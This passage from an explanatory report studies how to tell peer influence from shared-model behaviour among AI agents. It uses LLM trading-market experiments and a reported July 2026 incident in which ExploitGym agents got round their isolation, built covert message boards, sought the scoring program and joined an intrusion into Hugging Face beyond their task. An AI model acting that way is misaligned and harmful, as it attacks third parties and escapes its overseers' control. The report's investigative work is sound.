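throughout. No news about the value arrives during trading, so if the price moves far from 14, the traders moved it.

Henning and colleagues tested six models, with 20 copies of one model in each market, and ran 19 markets with people for comparison. The square root of the average squared gap between price and value gives a typical distance from 14:

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | Closest pattern, according to the study |
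|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Rational |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Rational |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Erratic |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Human-like |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Human-like |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Human-like |
| People (average price) | 20.7 | |

Most of the models priced the share near its value, and all six came much closer than people did. But only two of the six were rational under the study's own classification, which is a weaker result than its summary's claim that the models were generally "textbook-rational". The instructions also told traders that shares would convert to 14 at the end and warned them about paying more than that in the last rounds.

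When four agents from each of the six models traded in one market, two of three runs stayed near 14 and the third produced a bubble. With so few runs, the true chance of a bubble could be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used nearly the same market with 14 models and found that the average price rose above 14 and then fell back. But copies of DeepSeek V3 stayed almost exactly at 14, while copies of Llama 3.1 70B were typically about 11 units away. Copies of the newer Llama 3.3 70B were close to 14, so a company can't assume that error rates measured on one version of a model will hold for the next.

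Ouyang and Sui also introduced a known cause by changing every trader's prompt. Prompts that encouraged following trends made bubbles larger, and prompts that discouraged it made them smaller. Another language model scored the traders' written reasoning, and its scores reflected the change. This is only weak evidence that such scoring could find the cause of an ordinary episode, because the traders may have been repeating the wording of their prompts.

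### Bubbles without news

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market in which six agents forecast the next period's price for 50 periods and earn more the closer they come. The forecasts then determine the current price:

$$\text{price}=\frac{\text{average forecast}+3}{1.05}.$$

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects 5% interest, so the fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. If all the agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is about 98, so a shared forecast can be nearly correct even when it is far from the fundamental value.

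The researchers tested 15 models in markets where all six agents used the same one. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Five models produced bubbles, three stayed at or very near 60, and the other seven did neither. Each model's result rarely changed between runs, except for Qwen3-32B, which produced a bubble in 40% of its runs.

They then built a market from six different models, only two of which had produced bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in 52% of 50 runs that differed only in their random seeds. Some runs stayed calm for the first 25 periods and produced a bubble later, though no outside event occurred in any run. At that rate, three runs would all have the same outcome about a quarter of the time, and a researcher who ran only those three might wrongly conclude that the market was predictable.

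The best evidence of peer feedback comes from models that had forecast values at or near 60 in their own markets. When Saxena and colleagues placed GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a bubble-prone model, each first forecast 60 and then followed the trend. The rules had not changed, so the other agents' effect on the price must have caused the shift.

Both feedback through the price and the way the model forecasts were necessary for a bubble. When the researchers turned off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning and left everything else the same, its bubbles disappeared. A test that can only attribute bubbles to a single cause would therefore give a wrong answer.

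The 50 runs used one combination of models, and the markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B always produced bubbles, so the results do not describe mixed markets in general. Several of the newer models also recognised the published experiment when asked about it, which is another reason for the company to write new advisories instead of reusing real ones.

### When agreement steadies a market and when it doesn't

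Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, built both accurate information and a shared error into a simulated market. The value of a share starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and drops to 90 after two thirds. Some traders are language-model agents that receive a noisy estimate of the value. The rest are noise traders, which buy and sell at random. They measured performance by the tracking error, the average distance between price and value.

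As agents replaced noise traders, the tracking error fell steadily for all three models tested, to between 1.3 and 2.1 when every trader was an agent. Each condition had five runs. A further test added eight comments to what every agent read in each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the agents still kept the price closer to the value than noise traders did. When all eight claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high, the tracking error rose with the share of agents, reaching five to seven times the level in a market of noise traders alone. Under these comments, only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price towards the value, compared with 100% under the mixed comments.

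A simplified version of their market explains both results. Let s be the share of traders that are agents, and suppose that each trades in proportion to the gap between the price P and the value V that it believes in. The noise traders' orders cancel on average, so the price changes in each round by

$$P_t-P_{t-1}=k\,s\,(V-P_{t-1}),$$

where k measures how strongly orders move the price. If k is 0.1, the gap halves in about seven rounds when all the traders are agents and in about 14 when half are. More agents bring the price to V faster, whether or not V is correct. Independent errors in V would tend to cancel, but the false comments gave every agent the same error.

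The two results are therefore compatible. Agents that think alike can steady a market when their shared view is right, but they move the price away from the asset's value when that view is wrong. Measuring only how closely their trades agree would not distinguish these cases.

The size of the harm is less certain than its direction. Each condition had only three runs, and the false comments also instructed agents to trade on a lower estimate, so some of the harm may have come from agents following instructions rather than being persuaded. Volatility rose with the share of agents even under the mixed comments, but a price has to move to follow a changing value.

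Ross and colleagues also argue that more capable models pose a greater risk. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value. What remained was more alike in pairs of more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate observations. What remained of the trades could also include sensible reactions to trends or cash limits. The researchers did not vary the number of agents, so their claim that the risk persists however many take part rests on a formula.

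Because the true value is known, these markets also reveal errors in the reversal test. In Saxena and colleagues' markets, a bubble took an average of 2.7 periods to fall to half its peak with o3 and 13.7 with o3-mini, both OpenAI models. An analyst who waited five periods would detect a typical o3 bubble but miss a typical o3-mini one. Henning and colleagues' GPT-3.5 markets rose without ever crashing, so the test would miss that mispricing. In Ross and colleagues' market, the test could give a false alarm, because a price that correctly followed the value up to 120 and down to 90 would look like an overreaction to anyone who saw only the price.

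### What does not carry over to agents without a market

The company can reuse the method of these experiments, but not their error rates. Every trader in the experiments sees the same price, which summarizes what all the others have done, and can compare it with the dividends. The library agents have no such benchmark, and they read different messages from different colleagues.

A budget also limits how much influence a mistaken trader can have. In Henning and colleagues' market, nobody could borrow money or sell shares they didn't own, so an agent with 100 units of cash could buy only seven shares at 14. A coding agent can repeat a false claim in every channel because sending messages doesn't use up a budget. Saxena and colleagues' forecasters had no budget either, only a ceiling of 1,000 on each forecast, and some of their bubbles came close to it. The two studies also used different models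 and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the budget.

The biggest difference is that traders can profit by correcting a price, while the library agents gain nothing by correcting their colleagues. But even in a market, whether correcting a price is profitable depends on the rules. Saxena and colleagues rewarded accurate price forecasts, so an agent surrounded by trend-followers did best by predicting what they would do. Gemini 3 Flash earned 536 points a period this way, compared with 388 for the five copies of Qwen3-14B around it, and the bubbles rose and burst faster than when all six agents were Qwen3-14B.

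The company could assign some of its own agents to test other agents' claims and reward them for the errors they find. That would change the population, so the company would need to measure the error rates again.

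## Reaching a verdict on a real event

During a real event, the library company would have to act before it could finish most of these tests. Its 600 agents switched within 40 minutes, and even a small set of isolated runs might take an hour. So the company should start with the quickest tests and decide only what their results support.

### The first minutes

The company can start with its existing logs. The current rate of 15 switches a minute is far above normal. The company can also use the logs to see whether the switches began at a scheduled wake-up or just after an update, and which agents had read about a colleague's switch.

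That is enough to identify a schedule or an update as a possible cause and to rule out peer feedback for agents that had read nothing of the kind. It isn't enough to conclude that the other agents followed their peers, and a Hawkes fit with a constant background can't show that either.

Some factual checks are just as quick. The company can compare the version number in the advisory with the installed version in about a minute. If the versions differ, the advisory gives no reason to switch, regardless of why the agents moved.

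Suppose that 300 agents have switched after 20 minutes and another 300 are likely to follow. The company could pause them for an hour. If the switch is justified, the pause leaves 300 programs exposed to the flaw for longer, at an expected cost H. If it is unjustified, letting the agents continue means undoing 300 more switches, at a cost C. Let q be the probability that the switch is justified. Pausing is then cheaper on average when

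$$(1-q)\,C>qH,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If each switch costs $20 to undo, C is $6,000. If the hour of exposure costs $2,000, the company should pause unless it is at least 75% sure that the switch is justified. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and the hour costs $54,000, it should pause only if it is less than 10% sure.

This rule depends on whether the change is justified, not on its cause. The cause matters when the company chooses what to pause. Closing the channels helps only against peer feedback, while blocking all switches works whatever the cause. Before doing either, the company should save the agents' states and the model version, because it will need them for the later tests.

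### Within the hour

The next step is to give the same advisory to isolated agents. If 45 of 100 isolated agents switch, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Between 350 and 550 of the 1,000 agents would have switched alone, so contact accounts for between 50 and 250 of the 600 switches. If only five of the 100 switch, contact probably accounts for more than 480. A hundred runs are therefore enough to distinguish a mostly independent move from one that mostly depended on contact, but not to measure n precisely.

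The company can now decide whether closing the channels is worthwhile. If it wrongly blames peer feedback and closes them, agents lose access to useful test results and the misreading continues. If it wrongly blames the advisory and leaves them open, each new switch may trigger more switches. The company still needs the factual checks to tell whether the agents' reading is correct.

### The slower tests

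Replaying the whole population in parallel worlds, erasing peer messages and trying to reproduce the flaw can take days. With these tests, the company can estimate how many switches each cause accounts for, and assess whether the outcome would repeat and whether the evidence supported the change.

By then the move is over, and the company is deciding on permanent rules. If it wrongly concludes that the switch was unjustified, it may forbid agents to act on similar advisories and leave its programs exposed the next time. If it wrongly approves the switch, it leaves in place whatever caused the mistake.

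After a serious incident, the investigation may also have to cover how the developer trained the model. The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants AI companies to log misbehaviour by agents and, in the most serious cases, to examine the motives behind it and how training and deployment produced them.

### From test results to causes

In this table, a high n is one from a fit with a constant background. The last column needs separate evidence.

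| Results | Probable cause | Is the cause settled? | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High n, and most isolated agents also change | Each agent's own response to a common input | **Open:** a sound reading or a shared misreading | Yes, if the input is accurate and applies to these agents |
| High n, and few isolated agents change | Peer feedback | Yes, if the isolated agents received everything except peer messages | Yes, if the messages contained sound evidence |
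| More agents return than newly change once the company erases peer messages | Dependence on those messages | **Open:** evidence or social pressure | Yes, if the erased evidence supported the change |
| No reversal, and the change fails a factual check | A shared misreading, or peer influence that remains in notes and code | **Open** until isolated runs separate the two | No, if the evidence available at the time already showed the error |
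| The change follows an update and disappears when the company restores the old version | The update | Yes, for the update's role in the change | Depends on whether the new behaviour suits the facts |

Many real results will fall between the first two rows. If 30% of agents switch when isolated and 60% switch when they can interact, half of the move depended on contact. The company should report that share with its margin of error instead of choosing one cause.

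### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software weaknesses. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some began exchanging messages on an improvised board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

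The intrusion was not justified. Hugging Face was outside the agents' task, and METR found that many of them acknowledged this in their written reasoning. It is harder to establish whether they joined in because other agents persuaded them or because copies of the same model responded the same way to the same opportunity.

The investigation also shows how slow the last stage can be. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and had about 285 by the end of the second visit. OpenAI later estimated that those 285 contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. They received most of the final 1,300 transcripts on the third visit.

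### What the agents had read before they joined

METR worked out when each agent first found the board, first posted on it and first took part in the intrusion. It identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. On 11 July, after one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to more than 90%. Agents that found the board during the intrusion joined very quickly.

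This looks like peer feedback, but the analysis covers only agents that had used the board, so it can't show what agents with the same tasks would have done without it.

The other ExploitGym agents would not make a fair comparison either. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to use the board. Agents on the board were therefore more likely to have both a task no model had solved and more time to look for another way to pass. Either could have led them to Hugging Face without any persuasion.

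METR also built a database that matched messages with the agents that read them, but it counts a reading only if the agent then did something substantial with the message. Estimates of Δp, the effect of one message on an agent's chance of acting, would be too high if they were based on these data, because the data omit messages that agents read and ignored.

Some individual decisions are easier to trace. One agent read that a colleague had reproduced the method of getting in, judged this more important than its current project and switched to the intrusion. Messages could also stop an agent from acting. When one agent asked on the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another objected and the first dropped the plan. These cases are good evidence that messages affected decisions, but they don't show how many of the 700 depended on messages.

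### The agents' stated reasons

METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Stated reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
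| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Because the categories overlap, between 25 and 46 agents mentioned an assignment or a wish to help their peers. At least 54 mentioned neither. Those 54 still might not have joined alone, since an agent could want a better score for its own reasons and have learned from the board where to look. Other agents combined the two kinds of reason. One wrote that the intrusion was outside its intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

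The classifications are also uncertain. METR relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to make them and did not have time to check the results in detail. METR found that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

The cause of the agents' interest in the scoring program is also unclear. They believed that the program would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI's version didn't do this. METR traces the belief to the published paper on ExploitGym, but agents also repeated it to one another on the board. The belief could have been a shared misreading, a claim that spread through messages, or both.

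### Signs of a shared tendency

There is stronger evidence that copies of the model did similar things independently. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that others had started a board about five hours earlier. Two agents also created personal mailboxes about five hours apart. METR believes the second did not copy the first, and the second agent described the mailbox in its reasoning as a new convention. An analyst who had only the times of the two events could easily have counted the second mailbox as a child of the first.

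OpenAI also unintentionally ran something close to a reversal test. After discovering that earlier agents had compromised an internal system, it replaced the system on 6 July, which erased the messages those agents had left there. New ExploitGym agents started on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours some were exchanging messages, with no old ones to follow.

However, OpenAI reports that it had trained the internal model while agents were already using an improvised board, and found that training had reinforced this kind of communication. Deleting the messages could not remove what the model had learned. Contact between agents during training can therefore become part of the base model and later look like a shared-model response.

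These examples concern communication rather than the intrusion. There is less evidence about whether the model would have targeted Hugging Face without encouragement. An agent in training had searched the site in May for a file its task required, so the idea of looking there did not begin with the July board, but searching for a file is very different from joining an intrusion.

The timing of events doesn't settle the matter. METR had to reconstruct when each action happened. The median error in its checks was about 12 seconds, but some times may be wrong by hours. OpenAI had also launched agents in batches, which would bunch their arrivals on the board even without feedback. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs. An analyst who saw only the fall in activity might mistake it for a reversal.

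A Hawkes fit with a constant background would probably give a high n for this episode. Without the isolated response, the episode could belong in either of the first two rows of the table of causes.

### The isolated run that would have settled it

Simply removing the board would not have been enough. The news of a way into Hugging Face came from other agents, so an agent without the board would have missed both the discovery and any pressure to join. To separate the two, OpenAI could have run the internal model in a sealed simulation, with the same tasks and working time, under three conditions:

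| What each isolated agent receives | What the share that joins would measure |
|---|---|
| The task alone | How often the model targets Hugging Face without encouragement |
| The task and a plain notice of the discovery, with no mention of other agents | How often the model acts on the opportunity itself |
| The task, the notice and the original peer messages | How often it acts when colleagues' requests and example are added |

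The second condition is the most informative. If 85% of agents joined after reading the plain notice, the 90% seen on the board would mostly be due to agents that share a model responding to the discovery in the same way. If only 10% joined after reading the plain notice, but 90% joined with the peer messages, persuasion would be the main cause. A hundred runs in each condition would be enough to tell these results apart.

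METR could not run this test because it had no access to the internal model. METR reports that OpenAI's researchers had also lost access after the company deactivated and encrypted the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved, and the internal model might have behaved differently.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also gave models the instructions and surrounding software from its Codex product. Their tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its level under simpler research instructions. Shared instructions therefore matter a great deal. But the change could have affected both what an agent does alone and how it responds to colleagues, so the experiments don't distinguish a shared-model response from persuasion.

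OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. If all three were necessary, removing any one would have prevented the intrusion, as in the simulated flash crashes. The published evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that messages spread the discovery and changed some agents' decisions. It is still unclear how many agents needed persuading once they knew about the discovery.

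### Stopping before the cause is known

OpenAI did not need to answer that question before stopping the agents. On 27 June, its responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using an earlier board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to be stopped. OpenAI stopped the evaluations on 20 July, 23 days later and a week after the intrusion ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

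Under the cost rule, there was a strong case for a pause. The agents were already acting outside their limits, so the probability that their behaviour was justified was close to zero. A pause would have delayed an internal test, while continuing put other companies' systems at risk. Waiting for better evidence also risked letting the intrusion grow, since about 100 agents joined in the busiest hour.

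A pause on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion by itself. OpenAI paused several evaluations in early July, fixed the weakness it had found and erased the messages, but agents built a new board soon after the evaluations resumed. To restart safely, OpenAI would also have had to deal with the model's tendency to create such channels, or prevent the agents from reaching one another.
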